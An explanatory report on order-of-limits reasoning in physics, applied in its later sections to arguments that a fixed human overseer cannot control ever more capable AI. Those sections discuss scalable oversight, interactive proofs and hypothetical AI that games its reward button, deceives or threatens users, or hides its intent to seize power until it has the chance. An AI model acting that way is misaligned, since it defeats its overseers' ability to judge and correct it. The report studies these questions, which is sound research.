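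Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution contains another pair of limits that do not commute. They calculated the correlation C between the spins at time w and the same spins at time w + s, which is 1 if nothing has changed. When both times are long and comparable, they found

C = q × (w/(w + s))^ν,

where q and ν are constants between 0 and 1. Apart from q and the power, this is the first toy function, x/(x + y), with the waiting time as x and the measuring time as y. If s goes to infinity first, C goes to 0 and the old arrangement is lost. If w goes to infinity first, C stays at q however long the measurement then lasts. If s = cw, C stays at q/(1 + c)^ν. The system is always drifting away from where it was, but the drift takes about as long as the system has already aged. Cugliandolo and Kurchan call this weak ergodicity breaking. It coexists with the "true" kind, in which barriers that grow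 with the number of spins shut the system out of some states altogether.

The energy in this model also depends on the order of limits, unlike the energies of the magnets and crystals in the previous section. If the size goes to infinity first, the system stalls at a threshold energy and never reaches the lower-energy states that dominate equilibrium. When spins interact in groups of three and the temperature is close to zero, this report's calculation from the standard formulas gives a threshold of −1.155 per spin, in the model's units, and a lowest energy of −1.172. But *The out of equilibrium dynamics of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* finds no such threshold in another spin glass, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, where every pair of spins interacts. Quantities measured at a single time in that model, such as its susceptibilities, agree with their equilibrium values even though the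 system is still ageing.

Theorists in this line of work assumed that C always decays to zero when s goes to infinity first, but this does not hold everywhere. Dahlberg and colleagues describe recent simulations of spin glasses on sparse random networks in which part of the initial arrangement persisted even at very long times.

The best evidence that real samples are on the "size first" side is their coherence length, the typical width of the regions in which the spins have settled into a common pattern. In the copper–manganese crystals that Dahlberg and colleagues discuss, it reached about 320 to 390 atomic spacings after 10,000 to 20,000 seconds, which is tiny compared with an ordinary sample. In experiments on films, it grew no faster than about the 9.6th root of time. If that rate held, another tenfold increase would take more than a million years, by this report's arithmetic.

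Simulations give a more exact conversion between time and size. Correlations in a large system that is still aging match those of a smaller system in equilibrium. After 2³¹ steps (about two milliseconds of real time), the matching system is 32 spins on a side, and after 2²⁶ steps it is 24. A single conversion of this kind fails for the response to a magnetic field, which depends on the coherence lengths at both w and w + s.

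Thin films let experimenters vary the size. Dahlberg and colleagues explain that a film's thickness limits how wide its ordered regions can grow, which limits the height of the energy barriers. A film then appears to freeze at the temperature where crossing the highest barrier takes as long as the experiment. The crossing time follows an Arrhenius law like the one for grains. Thinner copper–manganese films do appear to freeze at lower temperatures. If the barrier does not change with temperature, a longer experiment would also lower the apparent freezing temperature.

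### Hyperion

Berry gives an example that involves quantum mechanics instead of size. Saturn's moon Hyperion tumbles chaotically, so tiny differences in its starting position grow exponentially. But an isolated rotating body has discrete quantum energy levels, so its motion is a sum of regular oscillations and cannot stay chaotic forever. Berry cites an unpublished calculation by Ronald Fox that the chaos would die out within a few decades.

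The two limits here are long time and small Planck's constant. Letting time go to infinity at a fixed value of the constant suppresses the chaos. The chaos remains if the constant goes to zero at any fixed time, because the gaps between the energy levels disappear. Faulkner notes that singular limits like this one, involving long times, are common in quantum chaos. Planck's constant is actually fixed, so letting it go to zero means considering bodies with more and more angular momentum, of which Hyperion has about 10⁶⁰ quanta.

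A common rule of thumb is that quantum and classical motion can diverge once chaos has magnified the smallest quantum uncertainty to the size of the whole system. If small differences grow by a factor of e every 100 days, an assumption made for illustration, growing by a factor of 10⁶⁰ takes 138 such periods, or about 38 years. A moon with ten times the angular momentum would take only 230 days longer. The relevant time grows exponentially with size for the magnetic grain, but only logarithmically here, so on this estimate even a modest increase in time can outweigh an enormous increase in size.

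Yet nobody expects Hyperion to stop tumbling chaotically, because the moon is not isolated. According to Berry, a single photon from the Sun destroys the quantum coherence that would suppress the chaos in about 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds. Contact with the environment is a third variable, and for Hyperion it overrides the comparison between time and Planck's constant. For the chaos to die out, the moon would have to be shielded from all sunlight and go unobserved for decades.

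## When taking limits in a given order is a mistake

Taking the field to zero before the number of spins goes to infinity gives a magnet with no preferred direction. This result is nearly right for a thousand spins in the Earth's field, but badly wrong for a gram of iron. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the mistake is applying the result to the iron.

An argument makes an order-of-limits error if it meets three conditions. The definition is this report's own.

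1. The conclusion rests on one order of limits. Usually one variable grows without bound while another stays fixed.
2. A different order, or a joint limit along some path, gives a different conclusion.
3. The system in question does not lie where the chosen order is a good guide.

An argument that meets only the first two conditions may be sound. *Entropic Fluctuations in Quantum Statistical Mechanics. An Introduction* (2011) discusses a chain of oscillators between two heat reservoirs. If the reservoirs are finite, the motion almost repeats itself, and the rate of entropy production goes to zero as time goes to infinity. A steady positive rate requires taking the reservoirs to infinite size before taking time to infinity, and the text states this order explicitly. This order suits any experiment that ends long before the reservoirs' finite size has an effect.

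Most arguments are less explicit about what they hold fixed. "Every magnet loses its direction eventually" mentions time but not the assumption that the magnet's size stays fixed. Similarly, arguments about AI often describe a system's capability growing without mentioning the assumption that its overseer stays the same.

### Extrapolation and false premises

Unlike an ordinary extrapolation error, an order-of-limits error can happen even if the trend continues beyond the range of the data. Suppose a researcher measures x/(x + y) at y = 10 for many values of x up to a million. The readings approach 1 and would keep doing so for larger x, so the extrapolation is sound at y = 10. But it gives the wrong answer for a system in which y equals x, where the value is 1/2. More measurements at y = 10 would only make the researcher more confident, so the researcher has to vary y to find the problem.

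An argument can also take its limits in a suitable order and still fail because a premise is false. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, discusses mean-field theory, which assumes that each spin responds only to the average of all the others. The theory takes the number of spins to infinity, which is reasonable for a large magnet. But it predicts that the magnetisation just below the critical temperature varies as the square root of the distance to that temperature, while experiments give a power of about 0.325. Halving the distance should therefore reduce the magnetisation by 29%, but the actual reduction is about 20%.

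An order-of-limits error can occur even when every premise is true. For any fixed y, x/(x + y) approaches 1 as x grows, and y is finite in any real system. The mistake is to infer that x/(x + y) is close to 1 whenever x is large, which would require the convergence to be uniform in y.

The two faults overlap if someone asserts that y stays fixed when it is growing. That premise is false, but the conclusion may still hold. If y grows in proportion to x, for example, the conclusion holds for x²/(x² + y) but not for x/(x + y).

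### The philosophers' dispute

Real samples are finite, so philosophers have argued about what the infinite-size limit describes. A magnet's equilibrium properties follow from its partition function. For N spins that each point up or down, this is a sum of 2^N positive exponentials, one for each arrangement of the spins. Such a sum is smooth when N is finite, so the magnetisation of a finite magnet cannot have a kink at any temperature. Batterman points out that the limits of infinite N and critical temperature therefore do not commute. If N goes to infinity before the temperature reaches its critical value, the magnetisation curve has a kink there. If the temperature reaches its critical value while N is still finite, there is no phase transition, however large N is.

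Batterman holds that boiling and the loss of magnetism are real physical discontinuities, and that a smooth curve, however steep, does not approximate a kinked one in the sense that matters. On this view, taking the system's size to infinity first is the only way to describe what happens. *Irreversibility, equilibrium and measurement in quantum mechanics* (2026) makes a similarly strong claim about why processes run in one direction when the microscopic equations are reversible. It takes the thermodynamic limit before the long-time limit, and maintains that no other mathematical structure can capture how this one-way behaviour emerges from many particles.

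Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that the mystery comes from looking at the wrong quantity. He considers a curve that equals −1 for x below −1/N, +1 for x above 1/N, and Nx in between. The curve is continuous at every finite N and discontinuous only in the limit, so a yes-or-no measure of continuity changes abruptly there. But the curve's values differ from the limit's only at nonzero x between −1/N and 1/N, a range that shrinks as N grows. Butterfield says the physically real behaviour is the weaker kind found at finite N, in this case a very steep rise.

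His curve depends only on the product Nx, so its two limits fail to commute, just as those of the locked block of spins do. His reply can therefore be read as a rule for choosing the order, namely that the infinite curve is a good guide wherever x is well outside the strip. In the philosopher John Norton's terms, this use of the infinite curve is an approximation, an inexact description of the real magnet. An idealisation would introduce a second, infinite magnet.

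We can treat Batterman's own pair of limits in the same way. In an infinite magnet, the correlation length, over which spins tend to vary together, grows without bound as the temperature approaches its critical value. Butterfield explains that a finite sample behaves as if it were infinite while this length is much smaller than the sample, and changes its behaviour when the two become comparable. For a rough estimate, we can take the correlation length to be the atomic spacing, 0.25 nanometres, multiplied by the fractional distance from the critical temperature raised to the power −0.63, the exponent for the three-dimensional Ising model. If the critical temperature is 1,000 K, a magnet one centimetre across stops behaving like an infinite one within about a billionth of a degree of that temperature, and a film 10 nanometres thick does so within about 3 degrees.

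Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, also argue that large finite systems represent phase transitions correctly, as "incipient singularities". Whether the kink is real doesn't affect which limit to take first for a kettle, since both sides would take the infinite-size limit first. It doesn't settle the order for the thin film either, because that depends on how the correlation length compares with the thickness.

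Other philosophers have usually taken Butterfield to require that the limiting behaviour already appear at some finite value. Palacios (2018), in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!*, adds that this value must be realistic. The infinite-size limit used for phase transitions meets this requirement, because the relevant properties of 10²³ particles differ negligibly from their limits, but infinite-time limits often do not.

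Palacios illustrates this with a model in which two dogs share N fleas. Every second, one flea chosen at random jumps to the other dog, and in the long run each dog has about half of them. In simulations with 100 fleas, the results matched the long-run distribution well after 10,000 jumps but not after 100, although 100 seconds is much longer than the time between jumps.

If all the fleas start on one dog, that dog's average excess over N/2 is multiplied by exactly 1 − 2/N with each jump. After t jumps, roughly e^(−2t/N) of the excess remains, so the result depends on t/N. With 100 fleas and one jump per second, the first dog still has 56.6 fleas on average after 100 seconds. Its average over those 100 seconds is about 72, and over 10,000 seconds it is about 50. If time goes to infinity first, the first dog keeps half of the fleas, but if N goes to infinity first, it keeps practically all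 of them. With a million fleas, the excess would take about four days to halve.

Even a very large number can be too small to justify relying on a result about the infinite limit. According to Palacios, a theorem of Khinchin's implies that deviations from the average disappear as the number of particles goes to infinity, but the theorem is too weak to rule out such deviations in nature, even with 10²³ particles. Whether a variable is large enough therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn.

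### Four questions about a limit

The dispute and the physical examples suggest four questions to ask about any argument that relies on a limit:

1. What stays fixed?
2. What is the scaling variable?
3. Where does the real system lie?
4. Does a third variable decide the outcome?

Butterfield describes a simple test case, Poincaré's theorem about a roulette wheel divided into N equal arcs, alternately red and black. The wheel may be biased towards some positions, as long as the probability density of where it stops never changes faster than some rate M. As N goes to infinity, the probability of red goes to 1/2 for any such bias.

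M stays fixed, so the bias stays as coarse as before while the arcs become ever finer. A limit can also be part of a definition, where it is harder to notice. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) observes that the mathematical definition of chaos involves two limits, infinite time and arbitrarily fine resolution.

We derived the scaling variable for the wheel, M/N, by comparing neighbouring arcs. If position is measured in turns, each arc has width 1/N. The slope of the density is at most M, so the density at matching points of two neighbouring arcs differs by at most M/N, and the arcs' probabilities differ by at most M/N². Adding up the N/2 pairs shows that the probability of red is within M/(4N) of 1/2. If M grows in proportion to N, the probability need not approach 1/2. For example, with the density 1 + cos(πNx) and a red arc centred on every peak, M is πN and the probability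 of red is about 0.82, however many arcs there are.

Suppose a real wheel has 36 arcs and a single broad bias, with a density that varies smoothly between 0.5 and 1.5. Then M is about 3.1, and the probability of red is within 0.022 of 1/2, so the infinite limit is a good guide even with only 36 arcs. The range also has an upper end. Butterfield notes that models of this kind become unrealistic long before the limit. On a wheel half a metre across, six billion arcs would each be about as wide as an atom. Batterman's example of a dripping tap has a similar range. Just before a drop breaks off, the shape of the thinning neck of water hardly depends on how the drop formed. The equations that predict this shape treat water as continuous, and they apply only while the neck is much thinner than the nozzle and much thicker than a molecule.

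For the wheel, the third variable is how hard the croupier spins it. If friction slows the wheel at a constant rate, it travels a distance proportional to the square of its starting speed, so a 1% variation in speed changes the distance by about 2%. A wheel that makes two turns then varies by 0.04 of a turn, or about one and a half arcs, and a skilled croupier might be able to favour red. A wheel that makes a hundred turns varies by two turns, which spreads the result over every arc. The number of turns determines M, so an argument about N and M alone may leave out what decides the outcome.

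People can disagree about a third variable's role. Berry's third variable for Hyperion was the moon's contact with its environment. Zurek and Paz give the same explanation in *Why We Don't Need Quantum Planetary Dynamics*, and estimate that an isolated Hyperion would depart from its classical motion after about 20 years. *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion* disputes that the environment restores classical behaviour, at least if "classical" means that the centre of the moon's quantum probability distribution follows a classical path. It argues that, by that standard, Hyperion should have stopped being classical long ago, and recommends comparing the quantum probabilities with classical probabilities instead. As with Butterfield's curve, whether Hyperion counts as classical depends on which quantity is considered.

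### Prediction, stress tests and proofs of impossibility

The charge of an order-of-limits error, in its simple form, applies only when someone uses limits to predict what a particular system will do. That person has to show that the system is in the range where the chosen order works, or prove a bound that makes the order irrelevant.

An engineer might stress-test a dam by asking what happens as the flood grows and the spillway, the channel that releases excess water, stays the same size. Pointing out that both could grow does not refute the test, because the engineer is not predicting an infinite flood or denying that somebody might enlarge the spillway. But every dam overflows in a large enough flood, so the limit alone cannot distinguish a good dam from a bad one. To make the test useful, the engineer has to find the size of flood at which the dam fails and compare it with the floods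 that could plausibly occur at the site. The engineer also needs some reason to think the spillway might stay as it is. If the owners have a funded plan to enlarge it, the test shows how much the dam's safety depends on that plan.

Passing an extreme test is reassuring only if moderate conditions are no more dangerous than extreme ones. A washing machine's drum often shakes hardest before it reaches full speed. The function xy/(x² + y²) similarly peaks at 1/2 when x and y are equal. If this function described a system's failure rate, tests with one variable at its extreme and the other fixed would miss the peak.

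An impossibility proof can go wrong without any error about limits if it excludes only a sharper mathematical version of the thing people care about. Batterman quotes the philosopher Craig Callender, who remarks that the smoothness of finite sums amounts to a mathematical proof that a finite system cannot undergo a phase transition. The proof covers every finite N, so it does not depend on an order of limits. But it excludes only a kink in a curve, and a finite amount of water in a kettle still boils because boiling requires only a very steep change. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal to say that a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy would develop a kink as N went to infinity, perhaps with the added condition that N is large enough.

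An argument that takes a limit also has to cover every case its conclusion covers. Suppose someone says that a large enough fixed y will keep x/(x + y) below 1/2 forever. Letting x grow while y stays fixed refutes this, because the value reaches 1/2 when x equals y. Whether y will stay fixed in practice is irrelevant, since the claim was about a fixed y. But the same limit does not prove that nothing can keep the value below 1/2. If y grows as 2x, the value stays at 1/3. Proving that nothing can keep it below 1/2 would take a proof for every path that x and y could follow, or a separate reason why y cannot grow that fast.

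## Arguments in which AI capability grows and the overseer stays fixed

Many people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe describe systems that become far more capable than the people who check their work. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents this view in full. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

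MIRI's case has several parts, including the goals AI systems acquire in training and their reasons to resist correction. The part about overseers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kinds that earn high ratings. MIRI holds that this method fails completely once the AI works on problems whose solutions people can't fully understand. It quotes a July 2023 announcement in which OpenAI conceded that humans won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

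This report reconstructs the argument as four premises:

1. AI capability will rise far above human ability.
2. The overseer's ability stays fixed.
3. Oversight fails once the capability gap, the difference in ability between the AI system and its overseer, is large enough.
4. The systems at issue have a gap that large.

Capability here means skill at intellectual work such as science, engineering and planning. The last two premises alone imply that oversight will fail. The first two are the reason for believing the fourth, because if the overseer never improves and the AI improves without bound, the gap between them must eventually pass any threshold.

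Holding the overseer fixed therefore sets the order of limits. If the AI stays fixed instead and the overseer improves without bound, the overseer overtakes the AI and the gap disappears. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays the same, and whether oversight works depends on the gap's initial size. This diagnosis is the report's own, and a brief search found nobody who objects to the argument in terms of the order of limits.

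The closest thing to it comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) responds to a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Christiano agrees with much of the list. He thinks there is probably no reward function (the rule or process that scores an AI's behaviour in training) that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. That is the result of taking capability to infinity while keeping the scoring process fixed. He then says he is most optimistic about a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained", which is a joint limit.

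Few people in this debate dispute that AI capability can rise far above ours. MIRI points to the board game Go, where, in about a year, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Christiano also expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" eventually and sees no strong technological barrier near the human level. The debate is about the other three premises.

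### Whether the overseer stays fixed

Taken literally, the premise that the overseer stays fixed is false, because overseers can use AI too. Christiano expects AI systems to suggest research ideas and find problems in them well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

The premise that the overseer stays fixed is easier to defend as an approximation, because the arguments depend on how fast the overseer improves relative to the AI, and human brains hardly improve at all. MIRI notes that the width of the birth canal has limited the growth of the human brain, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

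Better tools may not change this if a person still has to make the final decision. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The person in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because nobody understands the argument. Anyone who always rejects such proposals will permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

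A second AI system could check the physics, but then someone has to trust that system. MIRI calls plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs unsound. A checker weak enough to be safe may be too weak to help, and a stronger one may need its own overseer.

A calculation made for this report shows how much depends on the part that a person has to do. Suppose an AI system produces work C times as fast as a person can review it. AI tools speed up the review by the same factor C, except for a share s that a person must do unaided, including any checks on the tools themselves. The AI's output from one hour then takes sC + 1 − s hours to review, so the fraction of its work that the overseer can get through is

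1/(1 − s + sC).

| Speed of the AI (C) | Fraction reviewed if s = 5% | Fraction reviewed if s = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

If s is fixed and C goes to infinity, the fraction goes to 0, however good the tools are, but if C is fixed and s goes to 0, it goes to 1. Along the path s = c/C, it goes to 1/(1 + c) as C grows, just as x/(x + y) does when y = cx. The scaling variable is sC. An overseer with excellent tools therefore still counts as fixed if a constant share of the judging can only ever be done by a person. The premise that the overseer stays fixed fails if that share shrinks at least as fast as the AI speeds up.

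There is some reason to think the share could shrink. Christiano holds that in almost every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. He has also worked on factored cognition, a family of proposals for breaking a large judgement into small steps that people can check separately. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for a retrospective on 2022 posts, doubts that this can be done for the tasks that matter. Factored cognition is modelled on formal proof, where someone can verify each line without understanding the whole. But following a complicated informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking about its subject, and the review holds that nobody can learn that from one small piece.

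A fixed overseer eventually falls behind even if checking work is much easier than producing it. Suppose, for illustration, that judging work of capability C takes an ability of only √C. An overseer with an ability of 10 can then judge work up to C = 100 instead of C = 10. An overseer whose ability grows only as √C would keep up indefinitely. A fixed overseer is enough only if the ability needed for checking stops growing, as it does in certain proof systems.

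AI tools also help the people who are making AI more capable, and perhaps help them more. The review suggests that formally specifying objectives, and so producing training data, may be much easier for AI research than for alignment research. If so, the same tools would raise C faster than they lower s.

In his comment on the review, Yudkowsky writes that humanity "needs to back off and augment intelligence before proceeding", which means raising the overseer's ability first and AI capability afterwards. So he thinks the overseer's ability can be raised, but that people won't raise it in time unless they stop building more powerful AI. MIRI similarly thinks that the work could take multiple generations of researchers and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that long. On this reading, the premise is a forecast that AI capability will grow faster than the overseer's ability, and showing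 that overseers will improve somewhat doesn't refute it.

### Humans and ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, considers an extreme case in which the gap between AI and its human overseers is as large as the gap between humans and ants. He assumes that alignment is technically feasible and asks whether the result would be any good. He worries that a superintelligent AI would have options that people could not have imagined, so human concepts would be a poor guide to choosing among them.

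Conitzer writes imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have aligned with the ants' interests, since no human can give an example of an option that no human could think of. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the anteaters next to colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

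Stricter rules prevent the farms but make the humans much less useful. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they may not develop an antifungal, so many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light. Conitzer is not sure the question is meaningful, because ants that could understand it would no longer be the same kind of creature.

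Conitzer states his version of the second premise explicitly as a "no cyborgs and no biohacking assumption". Human brains stay roughly as they are, but knowledge, culture and tools may develop further, and people may talk to the AI much as they ordinarily communicate. He therefore holds fixed the range of things people can understand. This is a stronger challenge than the calculation about review time, which counts only hours, because faster tools would not help if nobody could judge a piece of work in any amount of time.

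The ant analogy shows that a large enough gap makes instruction and oversight hopeless, but not how large the gap must be, because ants differ from us in kind as well as degree. They can't write things down, run experiments or spend three generations on a hard problem. Conitzer considers whether language, culture and some help from AI could let human understanding keep expanding. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near a maximum, but sees no reason to be confident in it. His example is quantum physics, which physicists still struggle to understand intuitively a century after it was first developed.

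However, an overseer may not need intuitive understanding. In the quantum mechanics example, physicists without a good intuition for the theory can still calculate what it predicts and compare that with experiments, so they can catch a colleague's mistakes.

Similarly, overseeing a system doesn't always require predicting what it will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting the actions of AI systems is a more fundamental problem than aligning them, especially when the systems are more intelligent than the people predicting them, and that it may be insoluble. But a chess arbiter who can't predict the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can still see whether each one is legal. Whether a weak judge is enough depends on what has to be judged. The arbiter can't tell whether a legal move is good, and MIRI is concerned about plans whose long-term consequences humans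 can't judge.

### Which systems the argument is about

Conitzer wonders why so many talented researchers work on methods that look hopeless if the gap between AI and humans is like the one between humans and ants. He suggests that many of them, knowingly or not, have a smaller gap in mind. An AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, and people could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions. Or it might far outdo us in speed, scale or engineering while its general understanding remained worse than ours. Conitzer thinks the second case is more realistic and that such a system could still be disastrous.

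He also considers an AI that imitates people very well without deep understanding, and one that is not superintelligent but could build something that is. In another case, the AI surpasses us intellectually in every way but has no access to what it is like to be human. The overseer then has something the AI lacks, so a single number for the "gap" would be misleading. He adds that researchers may be working on these methods partly because they are concrete enough to study now. He asks researchers to say which situation they mean.

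MIRI does say. As a minimum, it asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which gives them about two hundred years of thinking every week. In the review calculation above, a C of 10,000 and a human share of 5% would leave the overseer able to review 0.2% of the work. To review half of it, the human share would have to fall to about 0.01%, or roughly a third of a second of human attention for each hour of ordinary reviewing. (MIRI grants that such a nation would not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time.)

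A system like that would almost certainly be in the region where a fixed overseer fails. It is an open question whether people will face one with nothing better than today's overseers, and Christiano thinks they won't. He says that Yudkowsky's picture of sudden doom is what would happen if someone were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. He expects that in practice slightly weaker systems would come first, and would either kill people in more boring ways or radically advance human research. He also sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a leap from training at low intelligence to operating at high intelligence, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases.

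MIRI answers that practice on weaker systems teaches too little, because many of the problems of superintelligence don't naturally appear at lower, safe levels of capability. Developers therefore have to solve them on the first critical try. An AI that would seize power if it could has no real opportunity to do so in a test, and may behave well until it has one. Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks researchers can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, for instance by studying deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous.

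This reply concerns the overseer as well as the AI. If experience with each generation of systems carries over to the next, the overseer's ability grows along with the AI's capability. If it doesn't, the overseer will have learned little by the time the dangerous system appears, and the premise of a fixed overseer is nearly right even after years of research.

How long AI stays near the human level also matters. In the comments on *The Problem*, someone suggested a more cautious wording, in which people usually stop being able to compete within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive at a task. Another participant objected that this would substantially complicate the argument for an AI takeover. During those years, overseers could use AI systems about as good as human professionals.

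Christiano's reply removes the guarantee of failure that comes from holding the overseer fixed, but it doesn't guarantee success. He expects both the AI's and the overseer's capabilities to grow, but he doesn't offer a bound on the gap between them. He also thinks the time between AI that has a large impact and AI that transforms the world beyond recognition is more likely to be years than decades, with a real chance that it is months.

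### The omnipotence test

Some arguments use the same limit as a design test rather than a prediction. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew all facts and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, only the program's lack of knowledge and power prevents it, and the designers should treat that as a bug. He compares it to rocket software that would make the engines explode whenever four planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years.

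Like the flood test for the dam, this is a stress test rather than a forecast, so it doesn't make an order-of-limits error. The test doesn't require literal omniscience to be possible. *The Power of Intelligence* gives a good reason to think it isn't, since most predictions about the future of a chaotic system can't be made reliably by any intelligence.

The weakness of the dam test was that every dam fails in a large enough flood. Yudkowsky's test avoids this because a design can pass by failing safely. Suppose programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in capability and press a pause button if they see one. This design fails the test because it assumes the programmers can always react in time. A design could pass if the AI itself detects the gain and suspends its work until someone approves the gain. Yudkowsky still sees a place for estimates of what an AI can really do, but as a second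 line of defence. His example is shielding the computer from radio signals after designing an AI that doesn't seek outside contact.

Failing the test is a reason to change a design, but it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Going from "this design would be disastrous if the AI were omnipotent" to "this design will be disastrous" treats the stress test as a forecast, which again requires all four premises.

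The test takes the AI's knowledge and power to infinity at once, and these two limits may not commute, though Yudkowsky does not make this point. Take an AI that acts on its best estimate of what its users want, and suppose that the harm it does equals its power P multiplied by an error that shrinks as 1/K, where K is its knowledge. The harm, P/K, grows without bound if power goes to infinity at fixed knowledge, and goes to zero if knowledge goes to infinity at fixed power. An AI that already knew everything would make no errors and could pass the test, even if the same design would do great damage with enormous power and middling knowledge. A careful designer would therefore test unlimited power at every level of knowledge. This fits Yudkowsky's aim of exposing any step that relies on the AI lacking some fact or option.

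### Methods that scale with capability

Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control* makes a related demand for techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable, without continuous innovation to keep pace. The slides for his 2017 talk of the same name add that whatever AI people would otherwise build should have an aligned version that is nearly as efficient, and that this should remain true as the ingredients of AI improve.

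Christiano wants one method of control that works at every level of capability, a demand that resembles uniform convergence. A separate method for each level would not help if researchers found the one they needed too late.

He gives two examples of methods that don't scale, one because it becomes unsafe as capability grows and the other because it becomes uncompetitive. In the first, a user presses a button to reward an AI for completing tasks. This works while the user can judge the results, but an AI that plans parties better than the user will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the parties would be good. It may also learn to deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. In the second, a car learns to drive by imitating people. It will copy their delay of a few hundred milliseconds before braking, so it will fall behind cars trained by other methods.

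Christiano is unusually clear about what he holds fixed. He writes that AI is not moving along a single scale of "capability", so it only makes sense to ask whether a method scales with a particular kind of progress. For reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward signal, he imagines progress continuing until the system chooses whatever output gets the highest reward. He assumes that nobody meanwhile gets better at designing rewards. He calls this assumption implausible and says he makes it to understand the problem of designing rewards, not to predict anything. In the essay, he guesses that no special work on control would be needed.

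He compares himself to an engineer working on car safety, who would not conclude that there was nothing to do because the next model would obviously include all reasonable precautions. It will include them only if someone works on them, and imagining a car without them is a way to find out which ones are needed.

Under this standard, Christiano still accepts methods that need some adaptation, for example if they make future systems 1% harder to deploy. He rejects those that depend on future researchers making discoveries that nobody can yet describe, or doing extra work that is large compared with AI research as a whole. Such a method could still succeed if the discoveries came in time. Failing the standard therefore shows that a method's safety depends on future research, but does not show that the research will fail.

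## When a fixed overseer is enough against unlimited capability

For some mathematical claims, a modest computer can catch a liar with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't have to improve as the liar does. The argument that a fixed overseer must eventually fail therefore rests on a false assumption, that a large enough capability gap defeats any kind of oversight.

In an interactive proof, a weak machine, the verifier, questions a powerful one, the prover, which may give false answers. The verifier must accept any true claim if the prover is honest (completeness), and it must have only a small probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does (soundness). The verifier's main advantage is that it picks its questions at random and the prover must answer each one before seeing the next.

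### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, due to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values. The prover claims that adding up the values of a polynomial g over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1 gives H. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so the verifier can't compute the sum itself. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026), one of many works that use the protocol, describes it as turning such a sum into a single evaluation of g at a random point.

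Both machines do arithmetic modulo a large prime, so numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The numbers from 0 to one less than the prime form a finite field. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives the steps:

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, sums g over all the others, and sends the result, a polynomial p in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = H and that the degree of p (its highest power) is no higher than g allows.
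3. The verifier picks a random number r from the field and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the remaining sum, with the first variable set to r, equals p(r).
4. They repeat this for each variable in turn. At the end every variable has a random value, and the verifier computes g once at that point to see whether it matches.

This small invented example uses g = x + y + 2xy and arithmetic modulo 101. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the true total is 6, but the prover claims 7. The honest first polynomial is 4x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 5 = 6, which would expose the false claim. The prover instead sends 5x + 1, which gives 1 + 6 = 7. The verifier picks x = 10, where the prover's polynomial gives 51 and the true one gives 41, so the prover must now defend the false claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 51. It sends 31y + 10, which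 adds up correctly. The verifier picks y = 7, where the prover's polynomial gives 25 (227 modulo 101) but g(10, 7) is 56, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The lines 5x + 1 and 4x + 1 meet only at x = 0, so the first lie would have escaped only if the verifier had happened to pick 0. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, a fact that *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) uses in a more general form. This is why the verifier checks the degree. Without that check, a prover could send a polynomial that is wrong at 0 and 1 but right almost everywhere else. Each round therefore gives a liar at most d chances out of the size of the field, and over all the rounds

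probability that a false claim passes ≤ (number of variables × degree) / field size.

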